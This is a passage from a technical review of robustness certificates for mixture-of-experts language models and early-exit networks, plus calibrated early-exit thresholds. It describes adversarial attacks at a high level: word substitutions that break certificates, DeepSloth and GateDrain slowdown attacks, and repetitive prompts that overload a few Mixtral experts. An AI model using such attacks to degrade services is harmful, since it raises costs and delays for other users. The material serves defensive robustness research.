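The experiments on mixtures of experts have a simpler problem. They mask 20% of the words, so a changed word stays visible in about 80% of the copies. We can't tell from the original votes how the model will react to the new word, so in the worst case all of those copies switch to a rival class. Only the other 20% are certain to keep their votes, which isn't enough to guarantee a majority. This vote therefore can't give a valid certificate for even one changed word in any text of two or more words.

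RanMASK's own test gives the same result. With β ≈ p and Δ = 0.8, the left side of the condition is 0.2p, which is far below 0.5. This seems inconsistent with the fact that 94 of 100 reviews got certificates.

The procedure that Zeng and colleagues print may explain it. It tries d = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the condition fails, then returns the value that failed, which is one more than the last value that passed. With 20% masking, d = 0 passes whenever the winner has a clear majority, but d = 1 fails, so the procedure returns 1. Their results fit this reading. On SST-2 they report a median certificate of one word at masking rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, where the condition allows none. If the baseline in the CertMoE experiments works the same way, almost every review with a clear majority would get a one-word certificate.

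In one violation, replacing "honest" with "franco" in a twelve-word sentence about a film changes the vote. About three quarters of the masked copies contain the new word, which is enough to explain the change without considering the experts.

Other work on masking supports the arithmetic. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers the case in which each token is masked independently with probability b and the certifier knows only the original vote share. The best possible lower limit on the share after d changes is then

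p − (1 − bᵈ)

or zero if this is negative. With b = 0.2 and one change, it is p − 0.8. The same paper does obtain certificates with 10% masking, but only by abandoning the majority rule. Its detector for harmful prompts raises an alarm if as few as 0.0046% of the copies look harmful. With a million copies per prompt, masking certified an average of two token changes for one model. When the researchers raised the threshold to 10% or 50%, the average certified radius fell to zero.

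Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) tuned RanMASK for Alpaca, a dense language model, in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, the paper that introduced SelfDenoise. The best masking rate on SST-2 was 10% for the smallest perturbations, but 80% once an attacker could change 5% of the words, which is about one word in a 19-word review. Below that level, an attacker often can't change a whole word, so light masking loses nothing.

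Other papers have also come to use p in place of β. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) does so for a dense BERT classifier that refills the masked words, and reports median certificates of one word with 10% masking. *RobustMask* (2025), a defence for search rankings, makes a similar replacement after measuring the average error, which was slightly larger at low masking rates.

### Could chance explain the violations?

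The stated 10% error allowance is too small to explain the broken certificates. At most about ten of 100 reviews should get a false certificate by chance, but attacks broke 31 of RanMASK's certificates on Qwen. Wang and colleagues calculate that a true violation rate of 10% would produce a result this extreme about once in a billion trials.

The attacks are also subject to sampling noise, because they judge each altered text by a vote of only 100 copies. If the right label's true share on an altered review is 55%, a vote of 100 copies will fall below 50% about 13% of the time. An attack that tries 20 such texts has a 94% chance of at least one apparent success, even though the smoothed classifier's true answer never changed. Re-running each counterexample with several thousand copies would remove most of these false alarms. Some of the reported violations may be false alarms, though probably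 not the ones that replace the main word in a short sentence.

The light masking and the small votes have nothing to do with experts, so a dense model should suffer from both. Wang and colleagues tested only mixtures of experts, so their experiments can't separate the effect of routing from these other causes. The missing control is to run RanMASK on a dense model at the same masking rate and attack its certificates with the same programs. The earlier RanMASK paper reports a similar test on the dense model RoBERTa. With 30% masking, the attack TextFooler changed the answer for 86% of the SST-2 reviews it tried. But TextFooler could change more than one word there, so these successes don't count as violations.

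Wang and colleagues raised the masking rate from 20% to 40% and concluded that changing the rate alone doesn't make ordinary certificates reliable. At 40%, TextFooler still broke 34% of the certificates. However, even 40% is too low for a majority vote to certify anything, because that requires masking more than half the words.

### Does CertMoE's pool contain the experts that the tokens use?

CertMoE has the same problems because both of its conditions contain the same kind of constant. Its β is the larger of two probabilities, and sampling from the original text can't measure the one for the attacker's altered text. The masking rate is again 20%, so 2βΔ is about 1.6β. By the averaging argument above, β is at least as large as the expert's own score q for some word. The gap between two scores can't exceed 1.6 times the larger one, so the printed condition can't hold for even one changed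 word. The condition on the vote can't hold either. Wang and colleagues leave the estimation of β and γ to a supplement, and the 64 certificates for Qwen must depend on estimates that are too low or on a step the paper doesn't describe.

Even if the routing condition held, it would not guarantee that the restricted sub-network matches the original model. They match only if every token's chosen experts are in the pool, and the method proves only that the experts most often on the list for the whole text stay in the pool.

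Suppose a text has 20 tokens and each uses four experts, for a total of 80 selections in one layer. Four popular experts account for ten selections each, and the other 40 selections go to 40 different experts. Even if the four popular experts are perfectly stable, a pool of 12 has room for only eight of the others, so 32 selections fall outside it. The sub-network has to send those tokens to other experts, so it computes something different from the original model, even on the unaltered text. A valid argument would need to show that the pool contains the experts each token selects, in every layer and in nearly every masked copy.

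The last step of the proof also equates, without justification, the sub-network's majority vote with the answer the original model gives when run once on the plain text. These can differ, as they can for any smoothed classifier.

An experiment on the size of the pool gives independent evidence that the bound fails. It used Qwen, SST-2 and RanMASK:

| Pool ratio ρ | Experts in pool | Certified | Violated |
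|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 64 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 24 | 69 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 36 | 84 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 48 | 93 | 41% |

When Wang and colleagues required exact routing stability, the method certified nothing. As expected, it certified more with larger pools, which should make containment easier to prove but the sub-network harder to certify. The theorem covers every pool size with the same 10% allowance for error, so if both proofs were valid, the violation rate would stay low at every size.

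Wang and colleagues attribute the jump to a permissive pool, which constrains routing less and leaves the sub-network with more possible choices to account for. That is true, but the second proof is supposed to account for those choices. They recommend fixing ρ in advance on separate validation texts. This avoids tuning on the test set, but a sound method's certificates would be true whatever the value of ρ.

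### Better proofs, or fewer certificates?

CertMoE succeeds partly by withholding many certificates, and it tends to withhold the ones that attacks violate. On Qwen and SST-2, RanMASK issued 94 certificates, of which 63 survived the attacks. CertMoE issued 64, of which 60 survived. If it had withdrawn 30 certificates at random, about 21 of the remaining 64 would have been violated, but only four were. On Phi it was less precise, removing all 34 violated certificates but also at least 22 that had survived.

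The best argument for CertMoE is that an unstable route may well be a sign that the answer is unstable too. The method also reports whether the routing or the vote caused it to withhold a certificate, which could help an engineer train a more robust model. It may be worth the extra computation as a warning system.

But the pool experiment suggests that filtering is only part of the explanation. Going from 12 experts to 24 added five certificates and 27 violations. If the larger pool certified all the reviews that the smaller one did, at least 22 reviews were certified with both pools but had certificates that survived attack with 12 experts and broke with 24. The attacks may have had more words to change, because a larger pool can give a larger radius. They may also have targeted a different function, since Wang and colleagues measure violations on whichever smoothed classifier each method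 uses. If that is the restricted sub-network, a surviving certificate is not direct evidence about the original model.

The evaluation of CertMoE omits the average certified radius, on the grounds that it means little when certificates are unreliable. Without it, readers can't tell how much easier CertMoE's certificates were to defend. A fair comparison would use the same radius for every method and attack the same function. It should also include a simple baseline that withholds the certificate whenever the vote is close.

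The results with no violations also need some caution. For DeepSeek with SelfDenoise on SST-2, the violation rate fell from 39% to zero, but CertMoE issued only 22 certificates. Even if the attacks found every counterexample, zero violations in 22 certificates is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

For now, the safer choice is ordinary smoothing of the whole model, with more than half of the words masked and β set to 1, although this lowers accuracy. On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues reported accuracy of 92.4% with 20% of the words masked, 83.3% with 70%, and 49.6% with 90%, which is no better than guessing.

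### What theory says about mixtures of experts

Other researchers have studied whether mixtures of experts are more robust than dense models, without certifying them. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, summarize a 2022 study by Puigcerver and colleagues as proving that mixtures have much smaller Lipschitz constants than comparable dense models. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, say more cautiously that mixtures can achieve a smaller constant.

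A smaller Lipschitz constant would help a certificate only if the proof also covers the jump at the gate, as the earlier example of a false certificate showed. One sound approach is to require the right label from every expert the gate might choose. Suppose the gate picks one of two experts, whose margins at the original input are 0.5 and 0.3, and each margin has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Both experts then give the right label within a radius of 0.3, so the result is correct whichever one the gate picks. Halving the constants would double this radius to 0.6.

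In 2025, Zhang and colleagues combined a standard mixture with a robust one to balance accuracy and robustness. Wang and colleagues classify both this work and the 2022 work as robustness analysis without a formal or probabilistic guarantee. The blend of two classifiers described earlier has a similar aim to the 2025 work, but it carries a guarantee if the robust classifier has a certified margin.

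Sun and colleagues themselves study random noise. They compare a dense linear model with a mixture that has the same total number of parameters, on data in which each example uses only one block of features. The dense model also receives noise from all the irrelevant blocks, so its best strategy is to shrink its weights. Take four equally common blocks, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. Their formulas give

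dense: 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5  mixture: 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

The dense model keeps half of each true weight and the mixture keeps 80%, which plausibly helps the mixture tolerate noise better. But the analysis assumes a nearly perfect gate, and an attacker would try to make the gate choose wrongly. The result also concerns average error, whereas a certificate has to cover the worst input in the ball.

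Pavlitska and colleagues tested mixtures of experts against deliberate attacks on CIFAR-100 photographs. They replaced parts of a ResNet with expert layers and found that a single expert layer late in the network made it more robust when combined with adversarial training. One of their methods for spreading inputs among the experts failed, and most inputs went to a few of them. Some of these heavily used experts were more robust alone than the whole network with its gate. This helps verification, because a network that always uses one expert has a fixed route and an ordinary verifier can handle it. The team reported only accuracy under attack, so it is not yet known how many inputs a verifier could certify for such an expert.

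### Bounding the choice directly

A deterministic verifier can also cover every possible choice at once. Suppose a layer selects two of four experts and mixes their outputs with positive weights that add up to one. For one output neuron, the experts' values over the ball lie in these ranges:

| Expert | Range of values | Can the gate select it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | Yes |
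| 3 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| 4 | −5 to −4 | No, two others always score higher |

A weighted average always lies within the range of the values it averages, so the neuron's value is between 0 and 3. This is true for every pair of experts, every set of weights and every pattern of switching within the ball. If the layer's weights add up to less than one, as in models that don't rescale them after selection, the range must also include zero.

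The method avoids listing routes, but the verifier has to bound every expert that might run, which could be 60 in a layer of Qwen, although the model runs only four. The ranges also widen with each layer. Since deterministic methods have barely scaled to GPT-2, this approach suits small networks with one or two expert layers, not the models Wang and colleagues tested.

### Channels, activations and tokens

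The same reasoning applies when a gate switches a channel on or off for each input. If a channel's value lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and the verifier can't tell whether its gate is on, the safe range is 0 to 0.5, because a switched-off channel outputs 0. The verifier needs only one pass, however many gates are uncertain. Pruning the channel permanently would remove the uncertainty about its gate.

Top-k activation keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Here the separate ranges can be much too loose, because they ignore how many neurons stay on. Take four neurons of which the layer keeps two:

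| Neuron | Range before selection | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to 6 | Always |
| B | 3 to 4 | Sometimes |
| C | 2 to 3.5 | Sometimes |
| D | 0 to 1 | Never |

Let the correct label's margin after selection be A − B − C, where A is at least 5, B is at most 4 and C is at most 3.5. The layer keeps exactly one of B and C and sets the other to zero. The margin is therefore at least 1 if it keeps B and at least 1.5 if it keeps C, so the answer is SAFE. A verifier that bounds B and C separately gets a lower limit of 5 − 4 − 3.5 = −2.5 and returns UNKNOWN. It can avoid this by checking the two cases or adding the constraint that exactly one of the two neurons is on.

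Token dropping is harder because changing one token can change which others are kept. Suppose a model keeps the ten highest-scoring tokens of a 20-token review. If an attacker replaces a low-scoring word with a high-scoring one, the later layers receive the new word but lose another token, which could be "not". A deterministic proof has to bound all the scores, including how the changed word affects its neighbours' scores through attention.

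Random dropping doesn't have this problem. When SelfDenoise masks more than 60% of the words, it deletes them instead of predicting replacements. The mask doesn't depend on the text, so the usual voting proof applies. The proof also covers a model that drops further tokens by score, as long as the model always gives the same output for the same text.

Vision transformers divide an image into small squares and treat each one as a token. An attacker who sticks a patch on an object changes a few of these squares completely. One family of certificates uses masks to cover the patch. *MRCert* (2026) gives the condition for certification that Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2022. An engineer chooses a set of masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The original image is certified if the classifier returns the same label under every pair of these masks. With 36 masks there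 are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself.

The condition depends only on the classifier's predictions, so it also applies to a transformer that drops tokens, provided the transformer always gives the same prediction for the same image. If a mask hides the patch, the masked image is the same whether or not the patch is present, so the transformer receives the same tokens and drops the same ones.

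This certificate covers a recovery procedure that works from masked versions of the image. As with smoothing, it does not cover the plain classifier, which a patch may still fool when the image is unmasked. *MRCert* proves that when this happens, the patched image can never satisfy the condition, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which differs from the classifier's output on the unmasked image. An engineer can therefore certify a clean photograph before deployment, but a system that later receives only the patched version can't use the same test to confirm that its output is safe.

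## Can the savings themselves be guaranteed?

A certificate for a label doesn't limit how much computation an input needs. This doesn't matter for a pruned network, which does the same arithmetic on every input, or for a mixture of experts that always runs four experts per token, which does a fixed amount per token. But early exits and token dropping save computation only on inputs that are easy for the network, and a small change can make an easy input hard, sometimes without changing its label.

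### Attacks on the savings

*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) showed how to slow down early-exit networks with an attack called DeepSloth. Ordinary attacks don't do this, because a network that is confidently wrong still exits early. On one VGG-16, an attack that cut accuracy to 10% made the network exit slightly earlier than before. DeepSloth pushes every exit towards giving all the labels equal confidence, so that none passes the threshold for exiting.

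They score a network's use of its exits from 0 (no image leaves early) to nearly 1 (almost every image leaves at once). These are the results for the VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 0.03, a little under 8/255:

| Attack | Use of exits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 88% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, favouring a wrong label | 0.01 | 4% |
| DeepSloth, favouring the right label | 0.02 | 81% |

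In the last row, the network still labels four in five images correctly but has lost nearly all its savings, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy might miss this attack.

The delay depends on where the layers run. Hong and colleagues ran the layers up to the first exit on a small device and the rest in the cloud. The attack raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that the device sent to the cloud from 5% to 96%, and the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. On a harder set of images, the device already sent 67% without an attack, so the delay rose only from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds.

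Adversarial training helped somewhat. It raised the use of exits under attack from 0.01 to about 0.32, but lowered it to between 0.53 and 0.61 on ordinary images. Training on DeepSloth's images resulted in exit use of 0.44 under attack and 0.74 without an attack, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 72%.

### Are current models any better protected?

Current models have the same weakness. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) surveys attacks on many kinds of adaptive model. One of these attacks, GateDrain, targets a device that answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the image to a larger cloud model. Changes of up to 8/255 per pixel raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. This roughly doubles the cloud's work, which a nearly full queue can't absorb. In a simulation, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests became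 ten times as long.

Some attacks preserve the label more reliably than DeepSloth does. Gu and colleagues' attack on vision transformers that drop tokens raised computation by 44% to 100% while keeping the original prediction. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) covers spiking networks, in which a neuron triggers operations only when it fires. Its attack multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 and preserved at least 98% of predictions. However, the attack took about four minutes to prepare for some inputs, too long for a live stream, and a single change reused on every input increased operations by only 9% to 24%.

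Changing the exit rule doesn't remove the problem. Some networks stop when several exits in a row agree, and *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that makes neighbouring exits disagree. Even a mixture of experts that does a fixed amount of arithmetic can slow down. When its experts run on separate processors, a repetitive prompt can send every token to the same few experts and leave the other processors idle. Gu and colleagues report that this made Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, take about three times as long.

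Many defences lower average computation without limiting the worst case. Twelve image-cleaning methods all failed against a version of GateDrain that accounted for them. Retraining an early-exit language model brought its average exit layer under attack back down from 11.5 to about 6, but accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 points. *MOAT* (2026) proposes randomly transforming inputs to protect token-dropping transformers, which may make attacks harder but sets no upper limit on computation.

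### A certificate for computation

The worst case for an early-exit network is simple to state: it runs every layer and every exit. A useful certificate would prove a lower limit for one ball. Let cₖ(x) be the highest confidence of any label at exit k. To guarantee that no input in the ball goes past exit j, a verifier must prove that

for every x in the ball, cₖ(x) > T for at least one k ≤ j

It can work through the exits in order:

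1. Search the ball for an input with c₁ ≤ T. If there is none, every input leaves at exit 1.
2. Otherwise, search for an input with both c₁ ≤ T and c₂ ≤ T. If there is none, every input leaves by exit 2.
3. Add one more exit each time, up to exit j. An input that still meets all the conditions is a counterexample, because it misses every exit so far.

Checking each condition cₖ ≤ T means comparing every label's confidence with T, so ten labels require ten comparisons per exit. If the verifier has already certified the label w throughout the ball, it only needs to check that w's confidence is at most T at each exit. No other label can be the first to pass the threshold anywhere in the ball, because the network would then return that label instead of w.

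The one-number network from earlier shows how a label can be certified when the savings are not. Its exit has confidence x + 0.35 in label A, its threshold is 0.9, and A's final margin is 0.58 − x. In the ball of radius 0.05 around 0.57, the centre has confidence 0.92 and exits early. Inputs from 0.52 to 0.55 miss the exit, but A wins at the final layer by at least 0.03, so the label is certified throughout the ball. If reaching the exit takes 2 units of computation and running the whole network takes 10, lowering the input from 0.57 to 0.53 multiplies the computation by five without changing the label.

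Now we add a second exit, after 5 units, whose confidence in A is 1.46 − x. Neither exit fires for every input in the ball, since the first exit's confidence falls as low as 0.87 and the second's as low as 0.84. But the two confidences add up to 1.81, so at least one of them is above 0.9. Every input therefore leaves at or before the second exit, and the certified limit drops from 10 units to 5. Checking the exits separately would miss this, so the verifier has to support conditions joined by "or", as recent versions of α,β-CROWN do.

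Proving that every input in the ball leaves at the first exit also proves that they all get the same label. Confidence changes continuously with the input, and two labels can't both exceed the 0.9 threshold. Between an input labelled A and one labelled B, there would therefore be inputs for which neither label passes the threshold, and these would not leave at the first exit. Proving that every input leaves by the second exit doesn't guarantee a single label, because some inputs could leave at the first with A and the rest at the second with B.

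A higher threshold makes the savings harder to certify. With ten labels, a lead of 4.39 over every other label guarantees an exit at T = 0.9, but at T = 0.99 the guarantee takes a lead of 6.79. A higher threshold can also make the label more robust, so a designer may have to choose between robustness and a firmer limit on computation.

### Has anyone certified such a limit?

No published work appears to have tried to guarantee the savings. Gu and colleagues found no complete system with a guaranteed worst-case response time under attack, and they call designing efficient networks around such a limit "a promising but largely unexplored direction".

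Elboher and colleagues have in effect proved some limits on computation, though they don't present them that way. When their faster algorithm returns SAFE at an early exit, it has also proved that no input in the ball goes past that exit, provided the comparison at exactly 0.9 is corrected. A proof that finishes at the last layer gives no such limit, but the 37 ResNet-18 proofs that finished at the first exit guarantee both the label and a limit on computation.

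Other work supplies parts of a fuller method. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) certifies a radius within which a prediction stays the same and remains confident, which is close to proving that the network exits early. But like other smoothing certificates, it covers a vote over noisy copies of the input, and processing those copies would take far more computation than the early exit saves.

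Engineers can already guarantee a maximum running time in milliseconds for networks without exits. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a controller for a small racing car that must respond every 100 milliseconds. On a processor built for predictable timing, the controller always finishes within 82.83 milliseconds. The analysis could guarantee the deadline only with fixed-point arithmetic, not with floating-point. Turning a certificate that every input leaves by exit 2 into a guarantee in milliseconds would require similar analysis, since memory access and other programs also affect running time.

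A designer can also limit computation by making the network answer at exit j, however unsure it is. The amount of computation is then certain, but the verifier has to certify the label given by this shortened network. In the example, stopping every input at the first exit would still give A across the ball, because A's confidence never falls below 0.87. The network would be less accurate on hard inputs that needed the later layers.

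### Calibrated thresholds

Researchers more often guarantee that exiting early does little harm on average. In *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021) set the exit rule so that early answers agree with the full model's at a rate the user chooses, with high confidence. They used conformal prediction, a family of methods that turns a model's results on held-out examples into a guarantee about new ones.

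Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, extended the idea to generated text, where the model can exit at a different layer for each token. A poor early token can affect everything after it, so their method, CALM, controls the difference between complete outputs. Let D measure this difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The user chooses a limit ε on the average difference and an allowed chance η that the calibration fails:

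P( average D(early output, full output) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − η

The average is over future prompts, and the probability is over the random choice of calibration prompts. To find a threshold, an engineer runs the full model on n held-out prompts, then runs the early-exit version on them at a very strict threshold and measures the average difference, m. If a statistical test rules out a true average above ε, the engineer tries a slightly lower threshold, and repeats this until the test fails. The engineer then uses the last threshold that passed.

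Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple test. If the true average were above ε, the chance of measuring m or less would be at most

e^(−2n(ε − m)²)

With 1,000 prompts and ε = 0.10, a measured difference of 0.05 gives 0.7%, which passes when η is 5%. A measured difference of 0.07 gives 17% and fails, even though 0.07 is below the limit of 0.10.

Schuster and colleagues report speedups of up to about three times on summarization, translation and question answering. In an experiment that showed room for larger savings, they let each token in an eight-layer model exit at the first layer whose prediction matched the last layer's. The model needed only 1.53 layers per token on average, with almost no loss of quality, but a real system can't know in advance which layer will match.

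Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, brought this approach, called risk control, to image classification and several other tasks. Their simplest rule chooses the lowest threshold λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here R(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration examples and B is the largest possible loss. If the loss is 1 when the early and full answers differ and 0 otherwise, the rule allows up to four disagreements in 100 examples at a 5% limit. It keeps the risk below the limit on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too low. Jazbec and colleagues also offer a stricter version that, like CALM's guarantee, holds with a stated probability. With the same examples and limit, and a 5% chance of failure, an exact binomial test would allow only one disagreement.

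The proof assumes that later exits do better on average, but not necessarily on every input. It needs no access to the network's internals, and comparing early answers with the full model's requires no labelled data.

None of this guarantees any savings, because Jazbec and colleagues fall back on the full model if no threshold passes. An engineer can use the same kind of inequality to put a statistical limit on average computation, by fixing the threshold and measuring computation on fresh examples. If 1,000 of them use 40% of the full computation on average, then with 95% confidence the long-run average is below 44%.

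### From classifiers to reasoning models

Recent versions mostly apply to language models that write long chains of reasoning, where exiting early means ending the reasoning rather than skipping layers. *LYNX* (2025) trains a small probe to judge whether the model is ready to answer, and calibrates the threshold to keep the share of wrong early exits near a chosen level. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a lower threshold, at which the model stops working on a problem it seems unlikely to solve. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains the model to give more useful confidence scores, and the trained model used fewer tokens for similar accuracy on competition mathematics.

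*SAFE-KD* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each exit in an image network. It addresses the error rate among inputs that leave early, which can be much higher than the rate over all inputs. If 100 of 1,000 images leave early and 20 of those get wrong answers, these errors amount to 2% of all images but 20% of the early answers. A user should check which rate a guarantee limits.

### Averages and worst cases

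A calibrated guarantee and a certificate cover different things:

| | Certificate for a ball | Calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over | Nothing; covers every input in the ball | Future inputs, and sometimes calibration sets too |
| If the inputs shift | Still true, but new inputs need new certificates | May no longer hold |
| If an attacker chooses the input | Holds within the ball | No protection |
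| Scale so far, with exits | Image networks of up to 34 million parameters | Reasoning language models |

Calibration works at a larger scale than certification because it only has to run the model on some examples. A certificate requires computing bounds on every layer up to the exit, which takes far longer.

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) states the usual condition that new inputs must be independent draws from the same source as the calibration data. Methods like these are often called "distribution-free", but *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) explains that this means only that the source can have any distribution. That distribution must still stay the same. Suppose early answers disagree with the full model on 2% of easy inputs and 20% of hard ones. If 10% of the calibration inputs are hard, the average disagreement is 3.8%, which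 meets a 5% limit. If the share of hard inputs later rises to 40%, the average becomes 9.2%.

An attacker can do more damage than a shift like this. Hong and colleagues set their exit thresholds on held-out images to limit the loss of accuracy, though without a formal guarantee, and their DeepSloth attack still removed nearly all the savings. A formal guarantee of agreement with the full model would not have prevented or revealed this, because an input that misses every early exit gets the full model's answer and so satisfies the guarantee.

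The two approaches can be combined, much as certified accuracy combines proofs about single images with a count over a test set. Suppose a verifier takes 1,000 randomly chosen images and proves for 600 of them that every input in the ball exits after 30% of the full computation. With 95% confidence, the same is true of at least 56% of future images from that source. Even if an attacker altered every image within its ball, the average computation per image would then be at most 0.56 × 30% + 0.44 × 100%, or about 61% of the full computation. The calculation requires proofs like those by Elboher and colleagues that ended at an early exit, but nobody seems to have reported such a bound for a real network.
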